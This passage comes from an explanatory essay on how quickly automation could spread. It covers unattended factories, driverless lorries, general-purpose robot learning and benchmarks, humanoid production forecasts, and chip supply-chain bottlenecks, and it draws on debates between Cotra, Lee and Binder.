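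The last few hundred metres to a customer's door are harder to automate. Starship Technologies makes a six-wheeled robot that carries lunches and groceries along pavements at about four miles an hour. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee saw the robots at George Mason University in Virginia around 2020 and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he says that six years later the company is far bigger but most places still don't have the robots. Starship reported having about 2,700 of them in late 2025, which is enough for a real business, but they make only a tiny share of the world's deliveries.

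### Unattended shifts and unattended factories

A Japanese government study that began in 1973 proposed a plant where ten people would do the work of about 750 and make some 2,000 different parts. Its goals explicitly included "self-reproduction", as Freitas and Merkle recount.

In January 1981, the machinery maker Fanuc opened a $38 million factory near Lake Yamanaka in which robots made other robots. The plant had about 100 staff and ran without people for one or two of its three daily shifts. Fanuc expected it to produce goods worth $70 million in its first year, and $300 million a year within five years with 200 staff. That would have more than doubled annual output per worker, from $700,000 to $1.5 million.

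The factory lost money and Fanuc eventually closed it. A new version opened in 1998. There, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a camera system and force sensors to correct errors in the position of parts. The robots could build more robots of the same kind, but only from parts that others supplied.

Running one shift unattended is much easier than running a whole factory that way. At a machine tool company in Leicester, an operator set up the machines at 6 pm and checked them at 9 pm, after which they ran alone until 7 am. At Haas Automation in California, the machine shop ran a second shift with almost nobody present, but people assembled the machines during the day. In 2002 Fanuc announced a robot cell that could cut metal for 72 hours without anyone there, long enough to cover a weekend.

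A simple calculation shows why it is hard to extend the time machines run unattended. Suppose a machine needs human help at random, on average once every 100 hours. The chance that it runs through a ten-hour night without help is *e*^(−10/100), or about 90%. If 20 such machines form a line that stops whenever one of them does, the chance falls to *e*^(−2), or 14%. For the same line to have a 90% chance of running for a month, each machine would have to average about 137,000 hours between stops, or nearly 16 years. A fault does less harm when the machines work independently, because it idles only one of them until morning.

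A few factories with simple or uniform products are more fully automated. Freitas and Merkle describe an IBM plant in Texas that made keyboards around the clock without anyone touching the product, although a few engineers looked after the machines and people drove the lorries that brought materials. In 2024, Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing to make up to ten million phones a year. The company says the lines can run day and night without production workers, but they assemble components from other firms.

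Machines did 96% of the body assembly at Nissan's Zama plant in Japan as early as 1980, so a high degree of automation is nothing new. The jobs that were left have proved much more stubborn:

- Maintenance is necessary because tools wear out, coolant gets dirty and sensors fail. A factory that stopped doing it would run normally at first and then break down in many places at about the same time.
- Changeovers take place whenever the factory starts on a different product. Someone has to fit new clamps and tools, load new instructions, and adjust the machine until the first parts come out right. A line that makes one product for a year avoids most of this work, but a factory making all the parts for its own machines would have a great deal of it.
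- Flexible and odd-shaped parts rarely sit where a robot expects to find them. In 2004, according to Freitas and Merkle, people still did most of the work of routing cables, mounting optics and fitting sensors.
- Fault-finding begins when a line stops and nobody knows why. A jam at one station may be due to a worn cutter three stations earlier or a bad batch of steel, so the solution is often somewhere other than where the alarm sounded.

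Engineers also design the automated line. Freitas and Merkle observe that most robotic assembly must be developed and debugged for one product and one process. In their view, total automation in 2004 usually cost more than it was worth, and a mix of machines and people was cheaper.

### Why working machines spread slowly

A demonstration shows that a machine can do a job under some conditions. Before people adopt the machine widely, it also has to fail very rarely, cost little to repair, earn enough to pay for itself, comply with the law, and fit the places where people want to use it. Delays in meeting any of these requirements can look like a lack of technical progress.

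Rare failures held back self-driving cars for a decade. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago. Nobody predicted well when it would reach 99.99%, although that had seemed possible. A vehicle that meets 100 tricky situations a day makes one mistake a day at 99% and one every 100 days at 99.99%, but even at the higher rate a fleet of 1,000 vehicles makes ten a day. Developers find and fix the common problems quickly. The remaining problems appear less and less often, so finding each one and testing a fix takes more driving.

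The task is even harder for lorries, because they are heavy and need a long distance to stop. Paxton points out that motorways are easy for people but hard for machines, because what matters there is the risk of a catastrophe rather than the share of the journey that goes well. Showing that this risk is low also takes a lot of driving. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious crash rate is about 3/*N* per mile. Even a perfect record over Aurora's first 440,000 miles would have shown only that serious crashes happen less than once every 147,000 miles. Showing that they happen less than once every 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without one. A fleet of 200 lorries could drive that far in a year, but it would have to be on the road before the evidence was complete. Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence, and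 Aurora ran more than four million tests before its February release.

Many companies developing self-driving lorries ran out of money or gave up. Paxton lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which shut down, and Waymo and Uber, which stopped working on lorries. Kodiak moved from motorways to hauling sand on restricted sites, where it had about 35 lorries in 2025.

Repairs and thin margins seem to explain more of Starship's slow growth. Lee isn't certain of the cause, but suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to fix, the labour needed to maintain them, and low profits. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day and earns $2 on each after running costs. A $100 repair visit then takes five days' earnings, so a robot that breaks down every week has little left to pay for itself. The same robot would be a good investment if it broke down twice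 a year, but a video of it wouldn't show how often it breaks down.

Regulation can keep a machine that already works out of use. US rules required the driver of a stopped lorry to put warning triangles on the road behind it, which is impossible when the cab is empty. In October 2026 the federal regulator allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of drivers' and safety groups. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued to overturn the state's rules for driverless lorries days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits. Labour agreements also influence what ports automate, according to GAO. It is often difficult to tell in advance which of these rules will delay safe machines and which will protect people from unsafe ones.

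Finally, many machines need a site designed for them. In 2026, the English port of Felixstowe ordered enough driverless vehicles to bring its fleet to 100, and they share the terminal with human-driven ones. FleetPoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100* reports that they rely on a private 5G network, which carries their routes and positions, and on stations that replace an empty battery in five or six minutes. A large site can spread the cost of such equipment over more cargo, which may be why automated container terminals cover 75 hectares on average, compared with 52 for all container terminals. A public road, by contrast, has no single owner who could redesign it for driverless vehicles or profit from doing so.

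These causes help explain why mine trucks have spread faster than lorries. A mine can keep the public out, redesign its own roads, employ mechanics on site, and run an expensive truck almost continuously. Recent growth in China suggests that deployment can be very rapid in conditions this favourable, even without a new kind of AI.

### Whether general-purpose AI would spread faster

Cotra thinks the history of specialised robots may be a poor guide to future ones. In her debate with Lee, she draws a comparison with mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but once AI companies trained models on a very broad range of material, the models became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects robots to follow the same path and become able to learn jobs nobody specifically programmed them to do.

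Her argument depends on set-up costs. If automating a task takes $200,000 of engineering and saves a factory $20,000 a year in wages, the investment takes ten years to pay off, so the factory leaves the task to a person. A robot that could learn the task for $5,000 would recover that sum in three months. Factories contain huge numbers of small tasks like this, and general-purpose AI could make many of them worth automating at once. Improvements would also spread as software, without a team of engineers at every site.

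Lee replies that many tasks already have a simpler, cheaper and tougher robot that can do 90% of the work, as long as a person puts the box of parts beside it. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. He also points out that the motor in a robot's elbow will wear out however good its AI is. Cotra could answer that general-purpose robots might do the repairs as well, but they would first have to be reliable enough not to create more repair work than they complete. They would also need hands good enough for the job.

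Aurora's experience in 2026 offers some support for Cotra. Aurora says its software can now draft most of the map for a new route after one manual drive, with little or no human help, so adding a route takes far less time. In less than a year since launch, the company has also started driving at night and in bad weather, and expanded to a much larger region. Cotra's argument predicts savings like these, but the evidence comes from a company promoting its own product and concerns a single task.

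Other evidence from the same year favours Lee. Paxton describes Aurora's system as essentially traditional automation, made very robust with several kinds of sensor and many back-ups, so the leading driverless lorry is not yet general-purpose AI. Once the software worked, Aurora still had to replace prototype parts, expand its assembly line and obtain an exemption from the rule on warning triangles. Rare failures were also a long-running problem for driverless taxis, which now operate commercially in more than 20 cities, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Like Aurora's lorries, these taxis are built for a single job.

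General-purpose AI should therefore lower the cost of teaching a machine a new task before it lowers the other costs. It may also help engineers find rare failures and design parts that last longer. It would help less with union contracts or with a port's need to install a new network before the first driverless truck can run. A fair test of Cotra's view would be whether a single robot system could move between unrelated jobs, such as removing twistlocks one month and changing cutting tools the next, without a new engineering project each time.

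## Robots for general physical work

An industry that maintained itself would need machines for irregular jobs, such as repairing a pump, wiring a new motor, installing a press, or finding out why a line has stopped. People still do most of this work because each job is slightly different and few come up often enough to justify a special machine. If a pump in a copper smelter needs a two-hour repair once a year, a machine that could do only that repair would stand idle for the other 8,758 hours. A general-purpose robot could do other jobs in that time.

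These jobs are also spread across many places. In his debate with Cotra, Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or move through crawl spaces to connect it. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there for the last 1%. Lee guesses that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people for physical work, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Both agree that the number is uncertain. It depends heavily on how many odd jobs a single kind of robot can learn.

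### How a robot decides what to do

A robot clearing a table has to choose an object every few seconds but adjust its joints many times a second. Developers therefore usually split the work between two models.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses two models to control robots. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses images of the room to plan the steps and track progress. It sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns the instruction and camera images into joint movements. This second model is a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next movement. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. If a step fails, the robot can try again.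 Its longer tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

Planning physical tasks was easier to automate than carrying them out. In 2022, a Google system called SayCan already used a language model to list steps, such as fetching a rag before going to a spill, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that ordering the steps for making tea is easy and that the challenge is picking up the teapot and filling it.

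Robots learn that kind of skill largely by copying people. Someone performs the task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text, pictures and sometimes video, so it can recognise objects such as a teapot before the first demonstration.

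Demonstrations take a long time to collect, but simulation can supply more. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) offers over 10,000 hours of synthetic data covering more than 200 tasks. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to demonstrate that much. In March 2026 the research institute Ai2 announced models trained entirely in simulation that worked on real robots without further training. *Genie Sim 3.0* reports a similar result for its own data, but only under controlled conditions. Results also depend on how accurately the simulator models physics, and a tangled cable is much harder to simulate than a box.

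Some of this evidence supports Cotra's view that general-purpose AI will make new tasks cheap to automate. Parada reports that a small version of Google DeepMind's model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Reliability takes much more data. Holson warns that a robot that has learned to handle socks may fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

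General language models have also begun to control robots directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, and it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. But it pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* adds that Astra's lead depended on the choice of tasks. Astra did well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with those that need precision. Another model might have won if the 42 tasks had included a few more of the latter.

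### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a trial of it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Apptronik humanoid robots did kitting, which involved taking loose parts from bulk containers and arranging them on trays in the order each car required. After a few weeks of additional training, they succeeded 96% of the time.

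Filling trays with parts from a bin is real factory work, and it is harder than it sounds because the parts can lie in any position. It is also repetitive, unlike repair work. If 96% is the share of trays filled correctly and each tray takes two minutes, the robot would make a mistake about every 50 minutes. That is tolerable if the robot notices and corrects the mistake, but not if a person has to. A 20-step repair with a 96% chance of success at each step would succeed only 44% of the time if the robot could not recover from its mistakes.

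UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes two Google DeepMind employees. Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be hard to eliminate, and Carolina Parada says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks.

Google DeepMind's results for the previous version, from July 2026, show that a robot's skill can be uneven even across similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Version 2.5 raised success rates by 30–100%, according to UA.News, but even doubling the 36% rate would bring it only to 72%.

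Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a broader test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran in simulation. Nine general-purpose AI models each controlled a virtual humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. They were then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting.

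OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for walking through a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If that means ten successes out of ten on each, it completed only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the main difficulty. The models only got boxes onto a shelf by squeezing them between the robot's palms.

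| Task | Robot | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging car parts on trays | Humanoid | 96% | Working production lines |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Humanoid with five-fingered hands | 92% | Developer's own tests |
| Screwing in a light bulb | The same | 36% | Developer's own tests |
| Sealing a zip bag | The same | 40% | Developer's own tests |
| Picking objects up from the floor | Humanoid with other hands | 46% | Developer's own tests |
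| Picking up and placing objects | Two arms with two-fingered grippers | 74% | Developer's own tests |
| Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid | 61% | Unfamiliar scenes |

Better software around a model can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, a job a person could do in a few seconds. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes, and used $164 of AI processing per attempt, or about $329 per success. New controls let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once without waiting for another AI response. It then succeeded every time, in 4 minutes and for $13.

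To determine how long a robot can work alone, a factory needs a log of the hours worked and of every time someone had to reposition an object or restart the machine. A success rate does not show this, and videos of athletic robots are even less informative. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, but that the most impressive demonstrations of useful work involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. Rebuilding an engine takes hours, and the robot would have to remember what it had already done.

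Robots also have trouble in unfamiliar places. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface, but not on a rough, high-friction carpet. To address this, the engineers bought a lot of carpets. In an industry without people, machines would have to find and fix such weaknesses themselves.

### Whether the body or the mind is the limit

When a robot fails to load a washing machine, the cause may be crude hands or poor control. The distinction matters for forecasts because better control could reach every existing robot as a software update, whereas better hands would require new sensors and new robots.

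The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks robots' hands are a serious obstacle. According to Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, he argues that human touch is so sophisticated that robots lack sensors that could record the signals people rely on. If so, more demonstrations won't solve the problem, because the recordings will lack the information a robot needs to learn the task. Lee agrees that current hardware falls short, since lifting something without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

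Binder replies that hardware is not the bottleneck. People have done skilled work with remote manipulators for decades, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Factories can also mount tools directly on a robot's arm, so robots don't need tools made for human fingers. Cotra also suspects that intelligence limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did for self-driving cars, although she wants to learn more about touch.

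The hook is a good but imperfect example, because its wearer can feel some of the force through the cable and often has another hand to help. The remote manipulators also had human operators, so both examples show what a crude machine can do under excellent control. AI already controls the robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes, but it may be far from handling harder jobs, such as repairs, as well as a human operator could.

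In September 2025 Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, some of which he thought would require a sense of force, such as using a key or spreading peanut butter. Within about three months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with a robot that had no force sensors and relied on a camera near its fingers. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening, and the model infers the force from that. Holson had expected useful home robots to be at least 15 years away, and now says they are at least six years away.

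A camera does not help a robot find keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody knows yet how to solve that problem. Repairs often involve similar work, such as reaching behind a panel and feeling whether a connector has clicked into place. Touch sensors are still worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. Developers are starting to use them anyway, and Infobae reports that the training for Gemini Robotics 2.5 drew on a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation.

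Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely can show whether its hardware or its AI is the limitation. If the person succeeds at a reasonable speed where the AI fails, the hardware is good enough. Understanding AI applies this reasoning to the Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under human control, and concludes that the hardware could tend a bar but the software could not. Running the same comparison on a set of repair jobs would be far more useful than another dance demonstration.

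Based on the evidence so far, Binder and Cotra are probably right about work that robots can do using cameras, but Brooks's objection is still strong for work done by feel. A factory designed for robots could reduce the work done by feel by using parts that are easy to reach and connectors that visibly lock.

### Batteries, wear and repairs

A robot with good hands and control could still be a poor worker if it often had to stop for charging or repairs. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repairs after a few days.

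Battery life is probably the easiest of these problems to work around. If a robot works for two hours and charges for one, a factory needs three robots to keep two posts filled. If it can swap its battery in five minutes, it loses 4% of its time. A robot at a fixed post can run on mains power. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head to a robot with legs, partly because a humanoid that loses power falls over. Wheels are less useful for jobs that require climbing, such as work on telephone poles or on ladders inside smelters.

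Wear is harder to avoid, and robots with more joints break down more often. If each joint lasts 30,000 hours on average, or more than three years of continuous work, a robot with 30 joints will have one fail about every 1,000 hours, or every six weeks. Robots can't heal as people do, so worn gears have to be replaced. Some faults are also hard to trace. Older robots from Agility Robotics would occasionally shut down while crouching, and the cause turned out to be a chip that had flexed out of position over time.

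Whether robots could maintain one another depends on how often they break down and how long repairs take. If a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it, repairs use 10% of the robots' working time. If each repair took 50 hours, they would use half of it, and at 100 hours the robots would do nothing except repair each other. These figures leave out spare parts, which the system would also have to make. Lee notes that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. With tens of millions of robots, that would become an enormous industry in itself.

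### How quickly factories could make robots

The number of robots depends on manufacturing as well as on skill. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months for humanoids, every ten months for four-legged robots, and every eight years for arms. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

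The study estimates what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. It assumes ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. The estimates therefore describe the first few years of a boom, before machines do much of the building. They do not predict when robots will become that capable.

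Denain and Rivière think a new factory could be built in 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, while most Western countries need over two years. Converting an existing car plant in the United States could take 6 to 10 months. To estimate the space required, they start with Agility's factory in Oregon, which covers about 6,500 square metres and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that, or slightly less than one robot per square metre per year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would therefore take roughly 10 square kilometres of factory.

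Their estimate that these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, which is based on battery and car plants, looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and the same number of staff per square metre across 10 square kilometres would mean nearly 800,000 people. Large factories should need fewer people per robot, as Denain and Rivière point out, but it is hard to know how many fewer.

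Most components of humanoid robots are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect the supply. The main exception is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. Small electric motors spin fast but with little torque (turning force), and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with nearly 100 newton-metres, minus friction losses. The gears must fit very closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack at the shoulder lets a hand 60 centimetres from it move by about a millimetre.

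A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. In the study's basic design, six are planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Either supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The real limit is lower because other machines need these reducers too.

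The dispute over hands affects how many robots factories could build. The basic design also uses about 12 small strain wave gears, which fit in tight spaces such as wrists, and the supply would be enough for a million robots. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, the devices that produce movement, in each hand. If complex hands tripled the number of strain wave gears per robot to 36, the supply of that part alone would limit production to about 333,000 robots. If Binder is right that simple grippers are good enough, factories could make many more robots from the same parts.

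Reducer production can grow because it requires accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and doesn't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand soars.

For a sense of how fast whole industries can expand, they compare yearly growth before and after sudden shocks, mostly in wartime:

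| Case | Output multiplied each year by, before | After | Increase in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
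| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude synthetic rubber and drones. They then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. At that pace output multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and the shock would raise that to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, close to their own rounded range of 10–30 million.

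Constraints on factories and reducers lower the estimate. Denain and Rivière consider an annual production rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. A rate above 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. For four-legged robots, which need fewer precision parts, their central estimate is 8–15 million a year.

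More recent figures are broadly in line with the study's trend. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 and expects nearly 60,000 for the year, close to the 64,000 that doubling every six months from 16,000 would give. But the forecast depends on much higher shipments in the second half. The firm's growth rates imply that about 15,000 humanoids shipped in the second half of 2025, so shipments grew by only about a quarter in the next six months. The firm also reports that industrial and commercial uses now make up more than 70% of the market, which suggests that fewer buyers want humanoids only for research. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, have about three-quarters of the market, and the United States has banned imports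 of Chinese humanoids, so growth in production may not reach every country equally.

The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how many are made each year. If factories made 10 million humanoids a year, the number at work would level off at 30 million if each lasted three years, but at 5 million if each lasted six months. From then on, every new robot would replace one that had worn out.

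## Chips, minerals, energy and know-how

Even a robot with skilled hands needs control chips, copper for its motors and electricity. Producing all three takes know-how, whether from people or machines. Designers of self-copying factories usually leave chips until last.

### From quartz to a packaged chip

Chip-making starts with quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, grow a single large crystal from it, and saw the crystal into thin wafers. Much of the crucible quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a town in North Carolina that Hurricane Helene hit in 2024. TechInsights' *Chip Wars* reports that the storm had virtually no effect on chip markets, despite fears of a shortage. The mines soon began to recover, so the storm tested whether the industry's stocks could cover a short interruption, not whether the industry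 could do without the quartz.

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine uses light and a patterned mask to print the circuit in the resist, and an etching machine then removes the unprotected parts of the film. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers.

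Packaging turns the finished wafer into usable chips. For AI chips, this means placing processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and connecting them through an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires.

A handful of companies make the equipment for most of these steps. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, gives market shares from about 2021:

| Step | Equipment | Main suppliers |
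|---|---|---|
| Design | Design software | United States, 96% |
| Adding films | Plasma deposition machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
| Coating with resist | Coating machines | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
| Making masks | Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% |
| Printing the finest patterns | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
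| Printing slightly coarser patterns | Immersion lithography machines | ASML 91%, Nikon (Japan) 9% |
| Etching conductors | Dry etching machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84% |

A high market share does not prove that a machine is hard to copy. Few companies make the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, for example, but Lin notes that these are relatively simple, so other countries could probably learn to make them. EUV machines are among the hardest to copy. Each is about the size of a bus and can print details 13 nanometres across, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

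No country has the whole semiconductor supply chain. The OECD reports that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's wafer-processing capacity. The United States leads in design but has only 3% of assembly, testing and packaging capacity, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). China has a strong position in several minerals but, according to *When the Chips Are Down*, an analysis by the consultancy BRG, doesn't control the tools, software or optical systems.

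### How long fabs and lithography machines take

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after the customer orders it. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that building and testing one used to take about 22 weeks, and that ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and using clean-room space it had reserved for research. ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, from about 65 a year. If output grew by 30% every year, it would double in 2.6 years. ASML might expand faster if customers paid for it, but Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that the company could meet only about half of demand during the Covid boom.

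Fabs take longer to build. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 of them, told Semiconductor Digest that a very large one in Taiwan took about 20 months. He said that getting from permits and design to the first wafers usually takes 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. A large fab may have 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, or 100,000 in all. Construction takes 30–40 million hours of work, equivalent to 10,000 people working for 20 months.

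Historical averages show a much smaller gap between countries. TrendForce cites a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from breaking ground to production. The average was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. CSET starts counting after most of the design and paperwork, which may explain part of the difference from Blaschitz's figures. CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* quotes a White House report that calls American permitting slow and unpredictable. Governments could shorten permitting, but even in Japan, construction took an average of 584 days.

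### China's attempt to build its own chain

China is the best test of whether a large state can reproduce the chip supply chain. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated the site's power from how much heat that equipment could remove. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about a tenth of Colossus 2.

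China can build data centres quickly, typically in 12–18 months compared with 18–24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), and Inner Mongolia has a large surplus of electricity. But China lacks chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full report from Epoch AI attributes the gap to both quantity and quality, as Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and its newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

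Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 used South Korean memory and processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the world's most advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock of such parts to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese company CXMT has started to make a type of this memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

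China has money, engineers, electricity and a strong motive, so its slow progress is good evidence that nobody can copy the chip supply chain quickly from outside. An AI-run industry might have an easier task. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, but an industry that grew out of today's would start with those machines and the companies that make them. Countries have also caught up before. TechInsights notes that Taiwan and South Korea had no chip industry in the 1970s and are now the most advanced manufacturers.

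### Whether chips would limit growth

Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. One reader suspected that doubling the output of advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, though probably not enough of one to prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the necessary capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by building more at once.

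If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes two years to build, companies must start enough fabs today for an economy four times as large, so three fabs will be under construction for every one in operation. If the working fabs are 2% of the economy's capital, those under construction add at most another 6%, which is expensive but affordable.

The reader was not convinced that extra spending could speed up such a complex industry, and thought chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if not the first. This is a serious objection because even a small input can limit growth, as imported parts can in a self-copying factory. If ASML could double its output only every 2.6 years, a surplus of steel and concrete would not produce more EUV machines. Binder has not studied the chip industry in detail and accepts that a bottleneck within a larger sector might not show up in the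 economic data.

The answer also depends on how much computing a robot needs. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that matching a human brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about half the capacity of an H100. At that rate, the chips Nvidia will make in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, could run 46 million robots, far more than factories are likely to make each year this decade. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could run only 460,000 robots. Binder concedes that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth severely, but expects costs to fall before long.

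Another reader suggested relying on older, simpler chips. These are good enough for many parts of a robot, such as its motor controllers, but they cannot replace AI chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that the chips in cars and washing machines, typically with features of 28 nanometres or larger, contribute nothing to running a large AI model.

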